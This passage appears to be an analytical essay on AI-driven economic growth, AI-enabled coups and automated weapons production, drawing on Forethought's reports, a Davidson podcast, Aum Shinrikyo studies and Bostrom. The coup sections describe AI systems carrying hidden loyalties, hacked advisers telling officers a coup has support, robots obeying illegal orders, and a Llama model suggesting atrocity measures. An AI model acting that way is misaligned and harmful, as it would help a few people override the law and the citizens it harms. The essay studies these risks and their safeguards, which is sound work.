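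The simulations of future growth assume a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which produces more ideas. If automation continues as it has in business generally, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2 per cent and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe anything real. Slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), give a higher growth rate for 2040, 13 per cent.

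Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how strong the feedback is. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the case in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it:

feedback ≈ (0.5 + *x*/(1 − *σ*))/3

Here *x* is the initial percentage of human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually explodes if the result is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. The general business rate of 1.7 gives a result just under 1, a rate of 2 would give 1.1, and the computer industry's rate of about 4 gives 2. ChatGPT could easily be wrong by 0.3 percentage points, which is enough to change the forecast from steady to explosive growth, although either would take a very long time to become visible.

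Jones and Tonetti did not want to take a position on whether machines will ever do every task, so they ran each simulation with three endings. Machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3 per cent of the tasks, or the human share keeps shrinking but never quite disappears. In the long run, growth explodes with full automation, but with a permanent 3 per cent it falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. Yet if automation continues at its general historical pace, the three are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Past growth is therefore almost no help in deciding whether machines will ever do the last few tasks.

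### What the forecasts assume about AI

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate implies less than 1 per cent of extra output, and Aghion and Bunel's implies about 7 per cent.

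Binder criticises a Nobel laureate's estimate of about 1 per cent of GDP, evidently Acemoglu's, because it essentially holds AI at its 2023 capabilities for ten years. If that is right, the estimate may be reasonable for what businesses gain from chatbots like those of 2023, but it does not apply once machines can run a steelworks.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews growth models in which AI makes machines a close substitute for workers, but assigns no probability or date to this. In the simplest model, output is *AK* + *BL*, where *K* is machines, *L* is workers, and *A* is the number of machines a machine can build in a year. Machines alone are enough for exponential growth in this model, and growth speeds up further if *A* rises. The paper finds that growth accelerates dramatically in almost every standard model once machines can replicate themselves.

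Automating research alone has a less certain effect. Under typical estimates of how much harder new ideas become to find, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third of the population growth rate to one half, which would not be explosive growth. Progress could still be fast in the first years. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Some of the virtual researchers would presumably work on the tasks that machines could not yet do.

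Their review also covers a model with bottleneck tasks, and here the two camps turn out to be closer than they look. Let *b* be the share of tasks that machines can do, and measure machines by the number of workers they replace. People are the scarce input only if there is more machine labour on each automatable task than human labour on each remaining one:

*K*/*b* > *L*/(1 − *b*)

If 95 per cent of tasks can be automated, the economy is short of machines until there are 19 robot workers for every human. Up to that point, more machines mean more output, and the economy can grow as if every task could be automated.

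So the disagreement is mainly about how fast *b* rises. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to the economists' belief in weak links. But someone who believes in weak links can still expect very rapid growth if AI breaks most of the links at once.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, makes this argument. The author expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person around the end of the decade, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Once the remaining bottlenecks are no longer human, he writes, the elasticity "ceases to matter". This is correct as a claim about dependence on people but goes too far as a claim about growth, since he expects energy to become a bottleneck, and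 it would still matter how easily other inputs can replace energy. He bases his timing on the increasing length of the computer tasks that AI systems complete, but only asserts that the trend carries over to physical work.

Trammell and Korinek also discuss the concern that new kinds of work keep appearing, so anyone who measures progress against a list of today's tasks may underestimate how far away full automation is. They answer that people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and a machine that had all of them could also do any job invented later. This seems right in principle, but it doesn't help estimate when such a machine might exist or what it would cost.

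### Moving people to the last tasks

Binder accepts that a small set of tasks may resist automation but does not think this would change much, because workers freed from other tasks could do them. If people had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and he expects that someone will probably have automated the rest by then. The right-hand column of the table above shows this case, with fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti's simulations already include this effect, since their workers also concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

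The last 5 per cent of tasks could employ more or less than 5 per cent of workers. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. If so, the last tasks would need fewer people than average, and output could grow more than 20-fold. But if they occupied 20 per cent of workers, as might be the case with something like nursing, output could grow only fivefold.

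Skill is a more serious difficulty. Much of what an experienced maintenance engineer knows is not in any manual, and a redundant accountant cannot pick it up in a month. In the example with 100 workers, suppose only a fifth of the 95 freed workers can learn the remaining jobs. Then 24 people share five tasks, and output rises slightly less than fivefold. Training the newcomers would also take time from the people already doing the scarce work. Still, a novice wearing a camera and an earpiece might do much of an expert's job if an AI system could diagnose the fault and guide him through the repair.

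Legal approval is a separate obstacle because it does not depend on a machine's ability. If the law says that a licensed engineer must sign off every new chemical plant, an engineer is still needed even if a machine checks the drawings better. It is also unsettled who is responsible for a robot's mistakes. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) gives the example of a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ, and recommends compulsory testing and certification for such systems. Requirements of this kind could slow an industrial boom considerably, but a government can repeal them, unlike practical obstacles such as a shortage of electricians.

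Other work does not go faster with more people. Twenty boards of directors cannot run one company, and two governments cannot reach an agreement 20 times sooner by sending 20 times as many negotiators. Some research may be like this too. In one family of models that Trammell and Korinek review, experiments must be done in sequence, and adding researchers beyond a certain number hardly speeds up progress. This limit matters less for an economy that mostly copies factories it already knows how to build, because the tenth copy needs few new experiments and fewer board decisions than the first.

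Even where Binder's reply works, it shows only that the economy can keep growing, not that it can do without people. By the time production has grown 20-fold in his example, every worker is busy with a task that no machine can do, and a general strike would stop everything. Workers are in a weaker position earlier on, when only five people in a hundred do essential work and the 95 unemployed would like to replace them. How much power the five have depends on how hard their jobs are to learn. The tacit skill that undermines Binder's arithmetic would therefore also preserve some of the workers' old check on whoever owns the machines.

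### How far automation has got

Machines did an estimated 81 per cent of tasks in American private business in 2023, yet most adults still had jobs. The estimate covers tasks that already existed in 1950, and it counts ordinary machinery as well as AI. It fits the weak-link theory fairly well, since people did about a fifth of the tasks but received 58 per cent of the income. The automated share was more than 85 per cent in computers and electronics and about half in retail, where staff still stock shelves and deal with customers.

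Whether a firm uses AI is a poor measure of how much work it has automated, because a company that drafts its emails with a chatbot counts as a user just as much as one that has closed its accounts department. A better measure would be how often AI can complete a whole job that a client would pay for. Reliability on single steps can overstate this, because a system that gets each of 20 steps right 95 per cent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, completes only 36 per cent of jobs without an error.

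AI has probably taken over more of the work in software than in any other field. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. People still choose what to work on. Jones writes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

In other services the record is mixed. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more of them, on higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job. He also cites self-driving cars as an example of slow change. The American military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005, more than 20 years ago. Binder jokes that watching the Claude model run a small shop is like watching a child run a lemonade stand. The comparison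 is not a measurement, but it gives no reason to think Claude could be left in charge of a steelworks.

Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Perlo and colleagues add that some have completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little preparation. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, so price does not explain why most workplaces don't use robots. People still have to handle situations that were not covered in the robots' training. A robot trained in simulation often behaves differently in a real room, a problem engineers call the reality gap.

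Writers disagree about what is holding robots back. Binder thinks the hardware is good enough but the control is missing. Bayesian Investor thinks software is no longer the main obstacle and the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Perlo and colleagues also describe AI models for robots as more advanced than the machines. If a person can do a job by operating a robot, the hardware must be adequate for that job. Operators have handled radioactive material remotely since the late 1940s, and they have since built structures under the sea and performed surgery. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. These examples are good evidence that crude hands are enough for a lot of work. They are weaker evidence that the work would be cheap, because firms have mostly paid for remote control in places where a person could not go.

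None of these examples comes close to a chain of industries that sustains itself. A workshop may run all night without staff, but people load the material in the afternoon and clear jams and change worn tools in the morning. For production to be self-sufficient, machines would have to do this supporting work too, both in workshops and for the driverless trucks in Australian mines.

### How much automation each danger requires

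Jones and Tonetti name five kinds of work that people will probably still do for several decades: caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the wiring has much to do with making steel or machinery, and a company building a new factory can design the wiring so that a robot can install it. The other four, like babysitting and singing, do not prevent the industrial core from being automated.

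Trammell and Korinek describe a model of an economy in which machines build machines without human help, but making consumer goods takes both machines and people. In one version, where machines account for a third of the income in the consumer sector, the stock of machines could double every year while consumption doubled every three years. If people and machines were harder to substitute for each other, consumption growth might barely speed up.

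A divided economy of this kind is enough for an arms build-up. It is also enough for a state or company that wants to supply itself, provided the core has no gaps. A single gap could be serious if, for example, only foreign engineers could repair the machines that make its chips. A gap that a few hundred of its own technicians could fill would be a much weaker check on a ruler. He would still need their consent, but he could pay them extremely well or threaten their families far more easily than he could do either to 10 million workers.

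Neglect of people who are no longer needed requires much more automation. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation in which people permanently do 3 per cent of tasks, the share of income going to machine owners eventually falls to zero, because machines become so plentiful that only human work is scarce. Workers in that economy would be in an excellent bargaining position, and the government could tax their wages. This conclusion fails for owners who want only weapons or more factories, because they do not need to buy anything people make.

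Some dangers require neither an automated economy nor an automated core. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten its harms, because one broken link can stop a whole chain. By his estimate, an AI system with superhuman skill in software would add little to GDP, yet someone could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. People planning a coup would not need automated mining either, because the weapons already exist and they need machines only to replace the people who might refuse to help.

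## Seizing power without human helpers

A president who wants to shut down a parliament needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to block the doors. If they succeed, he still needs police, tax officials and engineers to keep working. Any of these people can refuse, delay or warn somebody. Machines might do the same jobs without objecting, but how much difference that would make depends on how much human objections have mattered so far.

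### Refusal as a check

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which could overturn the decree by a vote. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), lawmakers forced their way past the soldiers, and 190 of them voted the decree down. Martial law lasted about six hours. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the police and military "were not aggressive". The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, ruling that he had violated the political neutrality of the armed forces, Courthouse News reported. A court has since sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection.

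The soldiers went where Yoon sent them but used less force against the politicians than they could have. Some may have held back out of confusion rather than principle. Half-hearted obedience is probably more common than open mutiny, but it is hard to count because when it makes a plan fail, the failure looks like the result of bad planning.

Open refusal doesn't always stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the third in line dismissed the prosecutor that same evening. The refusals still turned the dismissal into a scandal of its own, and Nixon was out of office within ten months.

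The check failed in Chile, where the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973 and ended what Chin counts as 46 years of democratic rule. Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 per cent six months earlier, but this did not keep the military on his side. Plotters can often remove the people who would refuse an order before they give it. The army's commander, Carlos Prats, opposed a coup, but he had resigned in August after his fellow generals withdrew their support.

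In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain why officers go along with a coup. Singh argues that a military coup is mainly a problem of coordination. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to be on the winning side, so plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Some call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that all of them support the coup, and wait to see whether anyone contradicts them.

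The logic fits in one line. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Backing it gains him *b* if it succeeds and costs him *c* if it fails, compared with opposing it. He backs it if

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If an officer would lose four times as much by backing a failed coup as he would gain by backing a successful one, he joins once he thinks the chance of success is above 80 per cent. A broadcast from a captured radio station can raise that estimate in every barracks at once, so a small minority can win even if most officers dislike the plotters.

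### How AI could replace the helpers

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main argument about AI in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that is far more capable than the systems of April 2025 and surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. They identify three factors that would then make coups easier.

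The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, which puts his instructions above the law and the institution it works for. This can happen openly. In one of their stories, a military buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the engineers train them to follow both him and the law, without settling which comes first. The robots then obey some of his illegal orders.

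The second is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. The person most likely to arrange this is the head of an AI company, particularly if AI systems have already replaced the employees who might have noticed. Systems with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the systems they help build, some of which could end up in the armed forces. In 2025 researchers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Forethought judged that secretly doing this to a major system would be very difficult.

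The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have AI that is much better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anyone else's. They could use it directly, or ask it how to get obedient systems into the army.

The table lists the five main routes from these advantages to power, with a judgement on whether each would need factories that run without people.

| Route | Who is best placed | What must exist first | Needs automated production? |
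|---|---|---|---|
| Openly obedient military AI | Head of state | Robots in a substantial part of the armed forces | Not to seize power |
| Hidden loyalty in military AI | Head of an AI company | The same robots, and testers who miss the loyalty | Not to seize power |
| Hacking military AI | Whoever has much better hacking AI | Many robots that share a few security flaws | Not to seize power |
| Building a new force | A dominant AI company, or a head of state who can evade procurement rules | Factories and robots that need few workers | Yes |
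| Removing legal limits from within | Head of state | Obedient AI in government, or exclusive strategic advice | No |

The last and most familiar route is for a leader to take over courts and legislatures step by step. Davidson thinks that mature democracies have been robust against military coups but look less robust against this, and he gives Venezuela and Hungary as examples. Such leaders have had to offer their supporters an ideology and avoid asking for anything too outrageous. If AI systems did the work of the civil service, a leader could ask for more. He could also go after his opponents with laws that the state has never had enough staff to enforce. Forethought adds that taxes on AI companies might make him less dependent on his citizens' money.

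AI could also help with a traditional military coup. In another of the report's stories, most officers take strategic advice from the same AI system, which the plotters hack to tell every officer that the coup already has broad support. The message would work like a broadcast from the captured radio station, except that each officer would hear it from his own adviser.

Copies of one system also behave more alike than people do. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 88 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI system with the same instructions will probably all do the same thing, so if each copy also has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the overall risk is closer to 10 per cent. But if one copy refuses to help, the others probably will too, and the plotter can't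 look for a more pliable one.

Davidson says that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of the military robots on his side if the other 90 per cent are built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. That default would give him the inaction that Singh's plotters work hard to get from the rest of the army, even though it sounds like the safe choice.

### What has to be automated

Most of these routes need capable AI and a lot of robots, but not a self-sufficient economy. Human workers could build the robots, since they would believe they were supplying an ordinary army. The robots would also need little support during the coup. The fate of martial law in South Korea was decided in a single night, and a drone can operate that long on the batteries and ammunition it already has.

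Holding power takes longer than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because of widespread dissatisfaction. The military had the guns, but the country couldn't function without everyone else. A ruler with robot soldiers and human electricians would have the same problem, and within weeks he would need technicians to repair the soldiers too. He could threaten a few thousand technicians more easily than a whole population, so their refusal to work would be a weaker check than a general strike, but that check disappears only if production can run without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator with automated police and soldiers could put down uprisings, but he would still need someone or something to keep the power stations running.

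Building a new force is the exception, because it depends on automated production from the start. Raising a private army is normally slow and conspicuous, since it takes many people who might talk. In Forethought's scenario, an AI company replaces its staff, earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which disable the country's leading officials.

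Hiding the factories would be difficult. At Binder's rate of roughly one doubling a year, a secret plant that began by making 10,000 drones a year would take ten years to reach ten million a year. In the story, though, everyone can see the factories, and only the plan to convert them is secret. That is much more plausible, and it explains why the report recommends that governments supervise factories according to what they could make rather than what they make now.

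A company trying to seize power with drones would need either many more machines than the report's historical examples suggest or a way of disabling the army first. In those examples, about 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 did the same in Dahomey (now Benin), and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Gabon is an odd example, because French troops put the president back in office within days. More importantly, these plotters were soldiers, who could plausibly claim that the rest of the army supported them. A company that sent drones over the capital could not claim this and would look like an invader, so officers who would have stood aside for a general might well fight.

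### Control, rivals and obedience

The argument assumes that very few people control the most capable AI. Filan asked Davidson why arms manufacturers have never used their own fighter planes to stage a coup. Davidson wasn't aware of a case, and gave two reasons. First, weapons have needed soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the law. Second, there are several manufacturers, and they would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons remove the first obstacle. The second disappears only if one AI company's systems design or run nearly everything. Davidson thinks there may be just one, two or three companies at the frontier, and the second obstacle would be much weaker with one than with three.

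The size of the AI workforce is also very uncertain. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project might control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The world now has about 20 million full-time researchers, so the project could have from a quarter as many workers to 2,500 times as many, though even at the low end its AI workers might be more skilled. The claim that it could direct orders of magnitude more labour towards military research than the whole world does today is therefore safe only for the upper part of the range.

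The president's rivals, such as a ministry, a court or an opposition party, might have AI about as good as his, and then its strategic advice would give him little advantage. Hacking and building a new force depend most on a large lead in AI. Using an openly obedient robot army hardly requires one because, as Davidson points out, the strategy is obvious. If the president gets the robots to obey him, nobody can stop him, and even an excellent AI adviser wouldn't change that for an opposition party with no robots.

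Exclusive access became less hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to its own staff and selected outsiders because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access so they could fix weaknesses in their systems before others exploited them. This probably makes a coup by hacking harder, as long as the fixes come first. It also meant that one private company decided who could use its best tool to defend themselves. Nothing suggests that Anthropic abused this position, but a less scrupulous company could have held it.

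Forethought does not expect the machines to obey unlawful orders by default, because legislators, journalists and engineers would press for systems that follow the law. But existing military systems only follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for checking that orders are legal. Davidson thinks the American Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he is not confident that its text, written without robots in mind, would forbid an army of robots loyal to the president.

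Chatbots offer a little evidence about whether AI systems would obey harmful orders. *SocialHarmBench* (2025) contains requests modelled on historical atrocities. Asked for an AI tool based on the Khmer Rouge's methods of eliminating religious and cultural leaders, a Llama model suggested measures that ranged from false charges to assassination. This one answer shows that training a model to refuse such requests can fail, but not how often, or whether a weapon would carry out the plan. A robot soldier might also not understand what it was doing. Its commander could tell it that the people in the parliament building were armed terrorists, and it would have fewer ways than a human soldier to find out that they were not.

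Most of the routes become much harder if safeguards are in place before the robots are. Fear of a rival could lead a military to buy robots before testing them, but militaries also have long experience of looking for spies and sabotage. Davidson concedes that a real robot army would consist of hundreds of different systems that interact in complicated ways. A company might find it very hard to make sure it could control them all, which he counts as a serious technical obstacle to a coup by a company. The obstacle is smaller for a president who openly demands obedience, because he can have each system built to his specification.

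Filan argued that a chief executive would have another reason to hesitate, since anyone who built an AI with a hidden loyalty should wonder whether it also had hidden goals of its own. Davidson replied that the company might have good tests for this and would presumably have decided to release the system anyway. But he accepted that a coup would require spreading the system faster and further, which would make misplaced trust in it more dangerous.

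Asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He treated some steps as fairly likely, such as a few companies building superintelligent AI and their leaders wanting more influence. He gave about 40 per cent to each of two others, roughly that someone decides to do something egregious and that it works. Multiplying these gives 16 per cent, and the remaining doubts bring it down to about 10. He then wondered whether to add the company route and the presidential route together, which would raise the total. Since that could nearly double the estimate, it is best taken to mean that he considers the danger neither negligible nor likely.

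### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. One way is to keep the existing chain of command, with junior officers in charge of small groups of robots, so that a general can reach a large number of machines only through his subordinates. Another is to require several people to approve orders to large groups, with a court able to veto unlawful ones. People could then block a coup by refusing orders, as soldiers can now, and a few hundred officers might be enough to provide that check instead of a whole army, though a group that small is also easier to select for loyalty.

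Using several independent suppliers helps guard against hidden loyalties. Two AI companies could examine each other's systems, or one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both. However, the suppliers must not rely on a common source themselves. If three arms manufacturers all design their robots with the same AI model, a flaw in that model could reach every robot. Having several suppliers also does little to stop a president who openly tells each of them to put his orders first. They could refuse to sell, but he might have considerable power over them.

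The report also proposes a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. The switch would be useful against robots that joined a coup, but a plotter could also use it to turn off loyal robots, and a coup can succeed without the whole army's help if the rest does not act. The people who could use the switch would therefore need as much supervision as the people who command the robots.

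Many of the other safeguards concern AI companies. Outside auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties, with access to the models and the data and code that produced them. Companies would log how staff use their most capable systems, and protect those systems even from senior executives. They would also share strategic and political capabilities widely, so that nobody had them alone. But some of the same systems might help an individual who wanted to cause mass death rather than seize power, so the report suggests giving the more dangerous capabilities only to a range of trusted people, including legislators from more than one party.

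AI that refuses illegal orders is the most direct replacement for the human check. If it worked, it could be better than the original, because a machine has no career or family that anyone could threaten. But somebody has to decide what counts as illegal. If the AI follows the letter of the law, a lawyer may find a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. If it defers to a committee or a supreme court, its members could stage a coup themselves. Davidson suggested that the AI might predict how the judges would rule in good faith, and Filan replied that good faith is hard to define.

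A law-abiding robot army also offers little protection against a leader who changes the law. Someone who has filled the courts and the legislature with supporters can make most of his orders legal before he gives them. A human officer might still find them outrageous, but a robot that followed only the law would carry them out, unless its rules also protected elections or prohibited force against the country's own citizens. Forethought tentatively suggests prohibiting robots from using force against citizens, which would mean keeping a human army to deal with any human uprising at home.

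Filan raised the opposite worry, that machines might follow the law too strictly. The United States exists because some British subjects broke the law. If California tried to secede with wide support but no legal right, the designers of an automated army would have determined years earlier whose side it would take. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem. He said that people should think very carefully before automating a military, because doing so settles such questions in advance, even if only by accident.

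*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow for the kind of human disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war. It proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, because an enemy whose officers can refuse orders is less likely to start a war on one man's whim. Keeping people in control would also preserve a check on coups in every country that complied. Compliance would be hard to verify, since a drone with a human operator can look exactly like one without.

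Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that contracts and shared oversight are hard for one person to cancel, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. This seems right about opportunists, but it is less reassuring about someone who has already spent years weakening the courts.

A government could use the fear of a coup as a pretext for taking control of AI companies. If it expects its opponents to seize power with AI, it has a reason to put its own allies in charge of the companies, and it could call this oversight. Davidson prefers having several separate AI projects under regulation, which would make this harder than a single national project would because the government would have to capture more than one of them. He thinks even a single project could reduce the risk of a coup if its designers planned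 for it very carefully, mainly because so little constrains the companies or the executive now.

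## Ordering weapons from automated laboratories and factories

Someone who wants to kill a great many people, but not to govern, needs far fewer helpers than a president planning a coup, though he still needs some. Amodei's warning about the disturbed loner concerns knowledge, which a chatbot might supply. Making a weapon of mass killing also takes practical skill, equipment, suppliers willing to sell the materials, and usually a few accomplices who keep quiet. The worry is that automated laboratories and factories could provide all of these to anyone who pays.

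Each barrier removed can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker has, to use an invented figure, a one-in-five chance of getting past each of five independent barriers, his chance of getting past all of them is 1 in 3,125. A perfect adviser removes the knowledge barrier and raises this to 1 in 625. If a service also does the physical work and supplies the equipment, it rises to 1 in 25. Real barriers are not independent, because a competent group would be better at getting past all of them.

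### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet uncovered outside a government. It began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The main study of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led the project, and his team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* concentrates on the biological programme, which apparently never harmed anybody.

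The biological programme failed even though the cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and controlled about two dozen properties in Japan. The programme's head had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But the head lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, the skill that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

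The cult also had trouble with suppliers. It avoided the best ones, the collections that serve legitimate researchers, presumably because it feared that police could trace an order after an attack, although nobody was looking for such orders at the time. It looked elsewhere, and Bleek thinks it most likely never obtained an organism that could do harm.

About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out the crimes themselves. Ordinary members worked in the weapons facilities, often probably without knowing what they were for. The people who knew could not easily leave, since they had already taken part in crimes, and in 1989 the cult killed a disillusioned member who tried. This is a problem for the idea that great harm requires cooperation which people can refuse, because some of Aum's helpers did not know there was anything to refuse and the others were already too involved to refuse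 easily.

Outsiders interfered with the programme mostly by accident. In 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the cult's weapons facilities, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled them. The biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992. Later, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

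| What an attacker needs | What Aum had | What an automated service might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A doctor and a former virology student | Advice from an AI system |
| Skilled hands | Little practical experience with bacteria | Robots that carry out standard procedures |
| Equipment | Crude plants that it built itself | Professional instruments for hire |
| Materials | Sources that it hoped nobody could trace | A stocked inventory, if the supplier agrees to the job |
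| Accomplices | About a dozen insiders, and members who often did not know | Less need for either |

Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it. Better advice alone might therefore not have been enough. He also blames much of the failure on bungling, and warns against generalising from one very strange case. After its failures, Aum turned to chemical weapons, which killed people.

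The attack led several senior public figures and political scientists to predict a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No terrorist has since used such weapons to kill on the scale they feared. That is a reason to be careful with new forecasts, but all the barriers in the table were still in place during that period.

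### Two stories about small groups

Martin bases his rating for cheap weapons of mass killing on a story in which AI tools for persuasion, hacking and weapons design spread faster than governments can contain them. Terrorists use the persuasion tools to recruit scientists, and AI-guided factories may produce the weapons cheaply. Eventually a small, badly funded group with a stolen AI model causes a pandemic that kills more than half of humanity. The survivors are no safer, because many people still have the same technology. Martin also imagines a milder version in which inventing new weapons remains too expensive for small groups, but every cartel and militia can get autonomous drones. This leads to more civil wars and failed states.

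The story is not quite consistent about what it takes to make bioweapons. In Martin's account, they no longer require qualified scientists or laboratories, yet the police keep raiding terrorist laboratories, and the group that succeeds has one. Persuading experts to join would also be unnecessary if machines could replace them.

His discussion of the story is more careful. He finds a few ways in which dangerous weapons could spread widely, but none that could cause a global catastrophe and also avoid bottlenecks in the supply of materials. The scenario therefore needs someone to remove those bottlenecks, which an automated supplier could do. He also has to assume that defences fall behind and that enough people would use a weapon that might get out of control. He suspects the first assumption is too pessimistic. The second is partly why he rated the severity no higher than 8, since he sees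 little reason to expect that anyone would want to kill everybody.

An order for motors or one small aircraft might not look suspicious, but killing millions of people with drones would take an enormous number of them, and an order that large is hard to hide. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so the size of an order reveals much less about the harm the disease could do.

Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals focuses on motive. Companies sell cheap access to simulated worlds, and some customers compete to commit the worst atrocities there. It becomes normal to talk openly about destroying humanity, at first as a joke, but a few people come to mean it. Some want revenge for genocide or damage to the environment, some want AI to make a fresh start without humans, some want to end suffering, and some enjoy the feeling of power. Several groups then rehearse an attack with their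 AI systems until they have worked out all the problems, and carry it out.

The plot depends entirely on rehearsal and motive. Critch and Tsimerman do not describe where the groups get their weapons, who makes them or how the materials arrive. Their separate story about a robotics company's secret weapons programme gives more detail, describing robots that build and use the laboratory equipment.

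Rehearsal would help with whatever the simulator models accurately. A group could practise its timing and learn who has to be where. Laboratory work would be much harder to practise, because the simulator would have to predict how living material behaves in inexperienced hands, and Aum's troubles were largely of this sort. The company running the simulator might notice customers who repeatedly practised the same massacre, but if many others were competing on leaderboards for atrocities, it could have trouble telling them apart.

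### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Both stories are examples of a general argument. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but others would have rediscovered the secret, and nobody can remove all the glass and metal from the world. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

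Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing crimes, no reliable mechanism solves global problems, and people have very diverse motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

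The part that concerns small groups fits into a formula. If *N* people are able to attempt such an attack, *q* is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about

*P* = 1 − e^(−*Nqs*)

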